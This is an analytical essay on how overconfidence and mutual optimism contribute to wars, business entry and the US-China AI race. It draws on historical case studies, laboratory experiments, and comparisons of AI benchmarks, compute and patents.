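Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* includes crises that ended peacefully. It compares the outbreak of the First World War and the American war in Vietnam with the Munich crisis of 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Palaima (2005), in *US fights not for freedom*, a review of the book, lists the four signs of positive illusions that Johnson looks for:

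- leaders overestimate their own side
- they underestimate the enemy
- they neglect intelligence
- the two sides are mutually optimistic

In *Who dares wins*, a doctoral thesis on the same four cases, Johnson (2004) concludes that positive illusions were strong before the two wars and restrained in the two crises.

Vietnam fits the pattern well in some respects. According to Van Evera, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and the military chiefs thought in 1961 that 205,000 American troops would be enough. When the diplomat George Ball warned in July 1965 that the war might take half a million, McNamara called the figure "outrageous". The United States eventually sent 543,000 and still didn't win. North Vietnam's leaders were also too optimistic. In late 1963 they considered and dismissed the possibility that the United States would send up to 100,000 troops. Intelligence was also neglected.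 Palaima recounts that the presidential adviser Walt Rostow suppressed a government report arguing that bombing would not work, so it never reached the president.

Johnson attributes the difference between the cases largely to the type of government and how seriously its members debated the decision. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy and many of his advisers at first leaned toward an air strike on the Soviet missiles, but after several days of argument Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

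However, four cases are not enough to separate this explanation from others. Kennedy also faced an opponent with nuclear weapons, and when a war could be that destructive, even leaders who overrate their chances have good reason to settle. Palaima notes that Johnson considers several alternatives, including domestic politics and rational choice theory, and finds that they don't rule out a role for positive illusions. Overconfidence could therefore have contributed to the wars, but this doesn't show that they would have been avoided without it.

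Munich is awkward in a different way, because Britain may have avoided war in 1938 by being too pessimistic. Van Evera points out that Britain gave way partly because British civilians exaggerated the strength of German air power. He adds that giving way contributed to the failure to deter Germany in 1939. Replacing overconfidence with the opposite error may therefore only postpone a war.

### Secret allies

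A statistical test can include far more peaceful years than a set of case studies. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub published one in 2016, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*. They couldn't ask thousands of past governments how likely they thought they were to win, so they used secret alliances, which should have made rivals' estimates differ. A government with a secret ally knows it is stronger than its rival thinks.

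To see how this produces mutual optimism, suppose two states each have 100 units of military strength and a secret ally with another 50, and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. Each state counts 150 units for itself and 100 for its rival, so it puts its own chance at 60%. Their estimates add up to 120%, although the true odds are even. If only one state had a secret ally, the estimates would add up to 110%.

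Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely between states whose secret alliances gave them conflicting estimates of this kind. Their measure avoids two of the main weaknesses of the historical surveys, because it doesn't depend on quotations and researchers can calculate it without knowing whether a war followed. But governments expecting a war have more reason to look for secret allies, so some of the association could arise because approaching conflict leads to secret alliances.

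The test also concerns optimism that comes from private information, not from overconfidence. Bas and Schub's result is therefore good evidence for the bargaining theory of disagreement and for the danger of hidden capabilities, such as a company's unannounced AI model. It is not direct evidence that leaders are biased in their own favor.

### Bad luck and bravado

Historians who know how a war ended can easily mistake a reasonable gamble for overconfidence. Perfectly calibrated leaders who go to war only when they think they have a 70% chance of winning will still lose 30% of their wars, and in each of those a historian will find a leader who expected to win. Blainey made a related criticism of the idea that misunderstandings cause wars. A Hoover Institution article on his book quotes him calling it "a description masquerading as an explanation", since before every war at least one nation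 has miscalculated its bargaining power.

When both sides expect to win a war, at least one must be wrong, whoever goes on to win. 1914 is therefore a stronger case than wars in which only the loser's confidence is on record. The German general staff expected to defeat France in four weeks and the rest of its enemies within four months, while some Russian officers talked of reaching Berlin in six weeks. But mutual optimism can result from different information as well as from bias, as the example of the secret allies shows.

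Public statements are also difficult to use as evidence, because leaders have good reasons to sound more confident than they are. In August 1914 the German kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but he had reason to say so whatever he expected. That month the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by staying out, but in private he remarked that the lamps were going out all over Europe and would not be lit again in his lifetime.

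Plans and private reports are better evidence of overconfidence than speeches. In 1939 the Red Army warned its advance units in Finland not to cross the Swedish border by mistake, a strange precaution if commanders expected a hard fight. In July 1914 the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the Prussian general staff was counting on beating France in four weeks. Neither was meant to cheer up the public. Van Evera's survey contains both speeches and private evidence, and its conclusion would be more convincing if it gave the private evidence more weight. Johnson's case studies can do better because they follow a few decisions closely enough to compare what leaders said in public with what they said to each other.

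### Why confidence may rise as war approaches

In a 2011 brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney describe how people grew more confident of winning as war approached, in cases from 1914 to Iraq in 2003. This is puzzling because one might expect the approach of war to make people think more about what could go wrong.

Johnson and Tierney's explanation, the Rubicon theory of war, is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, making war with Rome inevitable. It borrows a distinction psychologists make between two mindsets. People who are still weighing a decision are in a deliberative mindset, in which they compare the options and pay attention to unwelcome information. Once they have decided, they switch to an implemental mindset and think about how to carry out the decision. They then tend to look for reasons to think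 it was right and to overrate their control over events.

The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney found this effect in a 1989 experiment. They asked some students to weigh an unresolved personal decision and others to plan how to carry out a project they had already chosen. All of them then tried to control a light by pressing or not pressing a button, which had no effect on the light. When the light came on often, the students who had been planning felt more in control of it than the others did.

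In Johnson and Tierney's theory, leaders make this switch when they come to believe that war is imminent, even if they haven't chosen it. Their confidence then rises without any new evidence about the enemy. This encourages riskier war plans and, if war is still avoidable, may prevent a last-minute settlement. In Fearon's $100 example, a rise from 60% to 80% in each side's estimate of its chance of winning would rule out a deal.

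The theory is a problem for the claim that confidence on the eve of war causes the decision to fight. If leaders become confident because they have decided to fight, the optimism that Van Evera found before so many wars is partly a result of those decisions. Overconfidence could still matter a lot in the days or weeks when leaders wrongly think it is too late to turn back, but it would explain less about how they reached that point.

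The Rubicon theory also offers an explanation for why states often seem fearful in peacetime and overconfident just before they fight. *The War Puzzle Revisited* (Johnson 2023) offers another. People give bad news more weight than equally good news, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. Johnson argues that this bias applies mainly to how we see other people and the world, while overconfidence applies to how we see ourselves. A government can therefore exaggerate both the threat from its neighbor and its own ability to deal with that threat.

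This explanation works well for fears about a rival's intentions. It works less well for the peacetime errors that Van Evera describes, in which governments underrate their own strength relative to the enemy's. Leaders overrate that same relative strength before wars, so a change over time seems a better explanation than a difference between self and others.

Another, simpler possibility is that governments that overrate themselves are more likely to start wars than governments that underrate themselves. Leaders on the eve of war would then be mostly optimists, even if their confidence had been constant for years. Since the Rubicon theory also predicts optimism on the eve of war, finding it can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to compare the same leaders' private estimates before and after they came to think war was unavoidable.

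### Fighting without much hope

Van Evera accepts that leaders sometimes fight although they think they will probably lose, for instance to preserve their country's honor or to direct public anger at foreigners instead of the government, but he considers this rare. Japan's leaders in 1941 came close to doing so. They saw some chance of beating the United States but weren't confident of it, and Japanese planners hoped that early victories would turn American opinion against the war. Even this case involved an illusion, though more about the enemy's will than its strength, since the attack on Pearl Harbor enraged Americans instead of discouraging them.

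Vietnam is disputed on the same grounds. In a 1979 history of American decisions about the war, Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued that presidents generally knew their prospects were poor and did what they thought necessary to avoid losing. McNamara's reaction to Ball suggests that some officials did underestimate the task. But if a president expected a stalemate and sent more troops anyway, overconfidence about winning does not explain the decision.

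Both patterns are easy to explain without overconfidence. In the earlier example of rivals dividing 1,000 units, a rival with logarithmic utility that can get only 10 units by settling should fight if it thinks its chance of winning is above 33%. A government that sees the available peace as a disaster can therefore choose war even when it expects to lose.

The tendency to gamble to avoid losses can have the same effect. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* gives an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon. Offered a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the gamble loses $900 on average. Renshon compares this to the debate over Iraq, in which withdrawing meant admitting defeat and sending more troops left some hope of victory. Kahneman and Renshon think that biases, including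 overconfidence, make wars more likely to start and harder to end. But Renshon doesn't think biases are the main explanation for decisions to go to war, and says ideology, national values and material constraints are also important.

Tierney's more recent work also focuses on a cause of war other than overconfidence. According to Swarthmore College's *What Drives War?*, his next book, *The Iron Dice*, is about how fatalism can trigger war. Tierney suggests that if China ever starts a war with the United States, it may be because its leaders think they have been backed into a corner. He advises convincing an adversary that it has more power and freedom of action than it thinks. This would be the wrong approach to an overconfident government, so the right policy depends on which problem the government has.

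### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Johnson's 2023 analysis applies both biases to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Johnson argues that Russia invaded because it exaggerated the threats to its security and believed it could remove them by force. It tried to seize Kyiv at the start of the war and failed. It also underestimated Ukraine's ability and will to resist, the breadth of the sanctions that followed, and how much help Ukraine would get from its allies. Van Evera found much the same errors about strength, will and allies in earlier wars.

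Exaggerated fear and overconfidence can together cause a war that neither would cause alone. Suppose a leader with logarithmic utility has a 40% chance of winning the 1,000 units but believes the chance is 55%. If a settlement would leave the leader with 100 units, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 67%, so the overconfident leader settles. Now suppose the leader's exaggerated fear is that a settlement would leave only 30 units. The threshold falls to 49%. A fearful leader who judged the odds correctly would still settle, but one who is also overconfident will fight.

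The invasion illustrates Johnson's argument well but is a weaker test of it, because analysts chose the case after the plan had failed. If Kyiv had fallen within days, many would have described the same beliefs as realistic. The attempt to take the capital at least suggests that Russia's confidence was more than bravado, because Russia risked soldiers' lives on it.

Johnson also notes that many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory. They had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so part of Russia's mistake probably came from evidence that misled them too, such as the relative size of the two armed forces. Vanity may have made the mistake worse, but a Russian leader without it could still have expected to win based on the same figures.

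## Overconfidence among entrepreneurs, executives and technology competitors

Business offers far more cases to study than war does. Historians have only a few dozen major wars, and they can rarely find out how leaders who stayed at peace rated their chances. But founders will often put a number on their odds, and experimenters can set up a small market in a laboratory and see who enters it.

### Too many entrants in a game of skill

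In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had groups of 12 to 16 people decide in each round whether to enter a market. Everyone knew the market's capacity, which was two, four, six or eight entrants. Entrants who ranked within that capacity shared $50, and the rest lost $10 each. With a capacity of four, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers' total loss would equal the $50 prize. Eleven entrants would lose $20 between them.

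A random draw decided the ranking in some rounds, and scores on a quiz or a set of puzzles decided it in others. More players entered the market when the ranking depended on skill. Someone who enters because they enjoy gambling should do so equally often in both kinds of round, so the difference suggests that players' beliefs about their own skill affected their choice. The players expected to make money themselves while the other entrants lost it.

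The extra entry was larger when people had volunteered knowing that skill at trivia would affect their pay. They seem to have thought they were better than most people and overlooked that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took confidence from its brilliant engineers when its rivals' engineers are just as brilliant.

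Grieco and Hogarth dispute the role of overconfidence. They argue that people like uncertain gambles on things they feel good at, so a football fan may prefer betting on a match to betting on a coin with the same chance of winning. Their experiment supported this explanation, although it also found reference group neglect. If they are right, a company could join a technology race even when it judges its odds correctly, so correcting its beliefs wouldn't keep it out.

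### Easy and hard contests

If Moore and Healy are right that people overestimate how they compare with others on easy tasks and underestimate it on hard ones, people should enter easy contests too often and hard ones too rarely. Cain, Moore and Haran tested this with 160 people in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (2013). Each person took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on for a prize. About two thirds chose the easy quiz, and doubling its prize made no significant difference. On average, participants correctly expected the easy quiz to attract more competitors. Given everyone's actual scores and choices, competing on the easy quiz was worth an average of $2.52 to those who chose it, while competing on the hard one was worth $5.09.

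In a second experiment, another 160 people could also take a small gamble instead of competing. The table compares the 103 who competed on the easy quiz with the 33 who competed on the hard one. Each column gives one group's scores, out of ten, on the quiz they chose.

| | Chose the easy quiz | Chose the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 7.40 | 2.30 |
| Own score, as they estimated it | 6.20 | 5.32 |
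| Average score of all 160 people | 7.32 | 1.86 |
| Average score, as they estimated it | 5.62 | 5.08 |
| Lead over the average | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Lead, as they estimated it | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The people who chose the hard quiz thought they had answered more than twice as many questions correctly as they had. But they were right to think they were better than average, and if anything they underestimated by how much. The people who chose the easy quiz underestimated their own scores but still overestimated their lead. Across the experiment, people's estimates of their relative standing, but not of their own scores, predicted which contest they entered.

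Even people who correctly believe they are above average may not have much of an advantage. Those who chose the hard quiz competed only against each other, so on average they had no lead.

Researchers disagree about whether entrants ignore their competitors or misjudge them. *What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) found that founders, professionals who had considered starting a company but hadn't, and players in an entry experiment all based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the competition. Cain and colleagues, however, asked half of the people in their second experiment to estimate everyone else's scores and choices before making their own choices. Of that half, 65% chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the others, which suggests that thinking about rivals doesn't help much when people know little about them.

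Moore and Healy's explanation depends on whether a task turns out to be harder or easier than people expected. An AI race therefore need not resemble the hard quiz, even though few tasks are harder than building the most capable AI in the world. Someone who does unexpectedly well concludes that the task was probably easier than expected for everyone, but also that they had more skill or luck than others.

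Suppose two AI developers each expected their models to gain 10 points on some index in a year, and both gained 20. If each thinks that half of its surprising success applies to everyone, it will guess that its rival gained 15 and believe it has pulled 5 points ahead. If they had expected to gain 30, each would guess that its rival had gained 25 and think it had fallen behind.

An AI race may therefore resemble the easy quiz after a run of unexpectedly good results and the hard quiz after disappointing ones. Moore and Healy point to a similar change in drivers, who tend to think they are worse than average when they start learning and better than average once they are experienced.

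### Founders and the selection of optimists

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third put it at 100%. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had at least a 70% chance. The researchers had expected cautious optimism because new businesses often fail.

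Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* says the last figure differs from the others because founders are fairly realistic about businesses like theirs, but give their own talents and ideas more weight than the usual odds when they think about their own venture. It also cites a study in which most founders expected their workforce to grow by 15.5% a year, when similar companies grew by only 3%.

According to Business Insider's *This Personality Trait Defines Successful Entrepreneurs*, two thirds of small American businesses are gone within ten years. This suggests that the owners were very overconfident, but closure is a rough measure of failure, because an owner may close a business to retire or may count three good years as a success. The owners also estimated their chances after committing themselves, and their confidence may be partly a result of that decision, as in the Rubicon theory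 of war.

Founders can also be too optimistic even if people in general are not. Suppose 1,000 people are considering the same kind of business, and each has a 30% chance of success. Their estimates of that chance are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and only people who put their chance above 50% go ahead. The roughly 91 people who do so think, on average, that they have a 57% chance, but only 30% of them will succeed.

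The founders still made a mistake, because they trusted their own estimates too much, which is a kind of overprecision. If they had known how unreliable those estimates were, they would have moved them toward the average before deciding, and hardly anyone would have started the business. The selection of optimists therefore depends on overprecision and doesn't require any general tendency to expect good news.

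Selection also helps explain how founders can stay confident in difficult fields. Cain and colleagues note that difficulty lowers people's opinion of how they rank against others, but the people who choose to compete are those who rank themselves highly. The two effects can cancel out, as they roughly did among the people who chose the hard quiz.

Very few people try to build the most advanced AI, and those who do have usually had to convince investors that they can succeed. This selects for optimism, so the general tendency of people to rank themselves too low on hard tasks is little reason to expect these competitors to do the same. Selection also makes overconfidence harder to fix. If one overconfident founder drops out, the person most eager to take over may be just as optimistic. Such selection applies less to governments as a whole, because the United States and China were not selected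 for optimism from a large pool of potential competitors. Their leaders may still be unusually optimistic, however.

### Overconfident chief executives

Chief executives rarely tell researchers how likely they think they are to succeed, so economists often infer their confidence from how they handle stock options, which let them buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Because an executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, it is usually prudent to cash in valuable options early and invest the money elsewhere. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate therefore treat executives who keep such options for a long time as overconfident.

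Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied this measure to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. The sample contained 627 chief executives at 290 companies, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent about 15% more on research and development and had 25 to 35% more patents, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. Taken at face value, these figures imply roughly 9 to 17% more patents, weighted the same way, for each dollar of research.

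Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh reported a similar result for 1993 to 2003 in a summary of their work for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012). Overconfident executives ran riskier projects and got more patents and citations from the same research spending, but only in innovative industries. Guo, Huang and Lu found that companies with more overconfident directors also innovated more, mainly when the chief executive was overconfident too.

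The link between option-holding and innovation seems fairly solid, but it is less clear that option-holding shows overconfidence. An executive may keep options because the company's laboratory has promising results that investors don't know about. The confidence would then be justified, and the patents would follow without any overconfidence. Or the executive may not mind risk, and so be more willing to fund risky research. A government's refusal to settle may likewise reflect private information or a tolerance for risk rather than overconfidence.

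Stated probabilities give more direct evidence. According to *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), top American finance executives gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's one-year return, but the return fell within those ranges 33% of the time. This is severe overprecision, but the forecasts were about the whole market, so they don't show that the executives overrated their own companies.

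Galasso and Simcoe also found a larger effect in more competitive industries. In their model, executives innovate to prove their ability, and success is stronger evidence of ability when competition is strong. Overconfident executives underestimate the chance of failure, so they are more eager to innovate. This is worrying for an AI race because it suggests that competition can increase the effect of an executive's overconfidence instead of curbing it.

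### When optimism benefits everyone else

Overconfidence can be bad for a company but good for society, partly because inventors usually capture only some of the value of what they invent. Business Insider quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that much of the world's progress is "driven by the delusional optimism of some people."

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. Success would be worth $40 million to the company and $100 million to society as a whole. A company that estimates the chance correctly turns the project down, because its expected return is $8 million. An overconfident company that thinks the chance is 30% expects $12 million and goes ahead. On average, the company loses $2 million and society as a whole gains $10 million.

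If the project also has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $20 million, and society now loses $10 million on average. If the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, its calculation hasn't changed, and its optimism now does harm. In this example, the benefit of overconfidence disappears once the chance of the accident reaches 0.5%.

Shared danger also changes the effect of having many competitors. When ten companies try to develop a drug and nine fail, the nine lose their money and everyone gets the drug. But if each of ten companies runs an independent 2% risk of a disaster that ruins everyone, there is an 18% chance that at least one causes it, and the others' successes don't make up for that.

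Selection makes this worse, because the developer that goes ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each decide independently whether to build a system that would do more harm than good, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding it is worth building. The chance that at least one builds it is then 58%.

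The studies of chief executives can't show whether AI companies' optimism is good for the world, because patents and citations measure useful inventions and leave out harm to outsiders. They do suggest that replacing every bold executive with a cautious one would lead to fewer useful inventions. That loss is worth accepting only where a failure would hurt many people besides the company's owners, as the worst AI accidents would.

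### Forecasts of AI progress

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected six months out tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Most other people underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off.

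Some of the largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

Even forecasters who expected very rapid AI progress underestimated it on some measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI development. They later raised the figure to 75%. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

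The leaders' fairly good record at predicting AI progress is evidence that they understand the technology, but only weak evidence that they can judge their own position in the race. If the heads of five companies all correctly predict that someone will reach a certain capability in 2028, and each expects their own company to get there first, at least four of them are wrong about who will win.

Companies can also misjudge how fast they will progress and still be right about who will finish first. If one company expects to reach the capability in 12 months and its rival in 18, and both take twice as long, they were wrong about the dates but right about the order. To judge the order, a company needs to know how its rival's unreleased work compares with its own, which it can't learn from the general trend.

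Fast progress could even distort leaders' view of their rank. In the earlier example, developers whose models improved faster than they expected each concluded that they had pulled ahead. Most people expected slower progress than occurred, so officials and investors who follow one company closely may have overrated it for the same reason. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. If they also expected slightly too much of their own companies, they would be a little too pessimistic about their position, unless selection or vanity outweighed this effect.

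## Judging who leads in AI when the measures disagree

Judging who is ahead in the race is even harder when people disagree about what counts as being ahead. One government can point to the best AI models and another to the most industrial robots, and both can sincerely believe they lead. Psychologists have found that individuals also tend to judge themselves favorably when they choose the standards.

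### Choosing one's own yardstick

In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg asked students to compare themselves with their peers on a range of traits. The students rated themselves more favorably on vague traits like sophistication, which can cover many kinds of behavior, than on traits with a fairly definite meaning, like punctuality.

In a later experiment, the researchers varied how many criteria the students could judge themselves by. The more criteria they had, the more readily they agreed that a trait, even a bad one, described them. This suggests that vanity isn't the whole explanation, because someone with many criteria can usually find one that fits. In a final experiment, some students had to use criteria that another person had written down, and their self-ratings fell. Listing their own criteria first made no difference.

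Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) mention a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. If good work means inspiring lectures to one professor and influential papers to another, both can be right by their own standards. The same may be true of drivers who think they are better than average.

Rivals can more easily disagree about who leads when there are more measures to choose from. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, and each has an even chance of leading on any one measure. With only one measure, only one country can claim to lead. With two independent measures, there is a 50% chance that each country leads on one. With five, there is a 94% chance that each leads on at least one.

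### The American lead in months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI models, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, is an American company. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 every model at the frontier of the index was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

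To express a lead in months, researchers work out how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one now. The answer depends heavily on the tests they use. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, released as a preview in April 2026, there are at least three answers:

- On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier.
- In the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company itself estimated that it was three to six months behind.
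- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that it was about eight months behind.

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI also calculated the two-month figure from DeepSeek's data. The table gives some of CAISI's own results, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
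| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Moving programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek would seem to have caught up if we looked only at mathematics, and to be far behind if we looked only at hacking. It did particularly badly on PortBench, a test that CAISI has not published. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so private tests are often better evidence of general ability than famous public ones.

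CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But it isn't neutral. NIST, which houses it, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and its interest in hacking reflects the US government's concerns. The gap between two months and eight resembles the students' final experiment, where self-ratings fell when somebody else supplied the criteria, though here the criteria came from an organization that works for the rival.

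Later estimates are no closer together. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares open and closed models rather than countries, though the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

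A gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to about eight points on its index, or two points a month. If the leaders had gained only one point a month, the same eight points would have been an eight-month lead. If the gap then grew to ten points while the leaders' pace doubled, the lead would shrink from eight months to five, and newspapers could report that the follower was catching up even though its models had fallen further behind.

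### When the gap is a percentage

Other comparisons put the two countries almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), concluded that the gap in model performance "has effectively closed" and that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, no Chinese model led during that period.

The likely reason is that Stanford used scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A model can write answers that people like without being able to solve the hardest problems. The best American model led on Arena by 2.7% in March 2026, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (ciw.news).

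The percentage gap between two Arena scores means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Suppose two models score 1,500 and 1,460, a gap of about 2.7%. On the standard scale for such ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, that preference rate would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

The same caution may apply to other widely quoted figures. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm that the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. A trend in one consistent series is some evidence that Chinese models were improving faster, but a 3% gap doesn't mean that China was 97% of the way to winning.

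### Chips, electricity and robots

Computing capacity is the clearest American advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

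The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity, which is far less even at the top of the range.

The size of the American advantage still depends on what researchers count. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, but China also has Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad too, which a count by location misses. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"), reports an estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

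China's strongest advantage may be electricity. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) argue that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap. But Horinger also shows that electricity isn't enough, because Huawei can't make enough good chips to use the plentiful power China already has. Electricity would matter much more if China solved its chip problem, or if American companies had chips they couldn't power.

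China leads on several other measures. According to ciw.news, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and holds 74.2% of AI patents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as probably the best open-weight model as of July 2026. On five of seven benchmarks, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, cost less to run than the American model closest to it in ability and price, with results across all seven ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

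The patent figures show how easily the answer can change with the measure used. China has nearly three quarters of AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of all citations. If both figures cover the same patents, the average American patent receives at least 2.9 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. A Chinese official counting patents and an American official counting citations could each use real figures to argue that their own country leads.

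Even the number of strong companies can favor either side. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Dozens of companies have more chances to find a new method. But if winning requires one enormous training run, spreading a tenth of the world's computing capacity over dozens of companies is a serious weakness.

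### Which measure will decide the race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They worry that two sides could go to war, each expecting to win. They cite, among other evidence, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many benchmarks claimed to measure something like reasoning without defining it clearly, the same kind of vagueness that helped the students.

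Even good comparisons are uncertain. Epoch now calculates how likely one model is to be better than another, and gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A ranking that lists Astra first leaves out the 28% chance that the order is wrong. Indexes of public models also exclude models that companies haven't released.

The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training models to imitate the outputs of American ones. If the accusation is correct, there is more reason to doubt that a fast follower could reach the next breakthrough first.

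It isn't even clear where the race ends. Rendall and colleagues note that many people expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress because of government priorities and constraints on the industry. If one country mainly wants superintelligence and the other mainly wants AI in its factories, both could get what they want, and a settlement should be easier. This would not hold if superintelligence let its owner take the factories as well.

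Rivals who agree on every fact can still both be optimistic about winning if they disagree about which measure matters. Suppose American and Chinese officials agree that the United States has an 85% chance of winning if computing capacity decides the race, but only a 35% chance if robots and electricity do. The Americans are 80% sure that computing capacity will be decisive, so they put their own chance at 75%. The Chinese are 80% sure that robots and electricity will be, so they put theirs at 55%. The two estimates add up to 130%, and sharing more data about chips or robots wouldn't change that.

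This much disagreement need not cause a race. In the earlier example of rivals dividing 1,000 units, the Americans would ask for 178 units and the Chinese for 45 if both had logarithmic utility. With square-root utility they would ask for 574 and 318, which still leaves room for a deal. Only rivals close to risk-neutral would be unable to agree.

A government can also favor a measure on which it leads without being biased. If it thinks robots will be decisive, it will spend money on them and probably end up with a lot of them, in which case the belief caused the lead. To show bias, we would need evidence that officials changed their minds about what matters after learning how they were doing, for instance that they began to consider chips less important after finding they couldn't buy any.

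The choice of measure can also affect racing without changing anyone's estimate of who is ahead. If the American lead is seven months of progress, a six-month pause that China ignores would use up nearly all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing capacity as China, and that the country therefore has room to slow down. Here greater confidence is a reason for restraint, as in the model of safety and speed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where a leader who feels far ahead has less need to hurry.

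### Claims to lead, compared with the evidence

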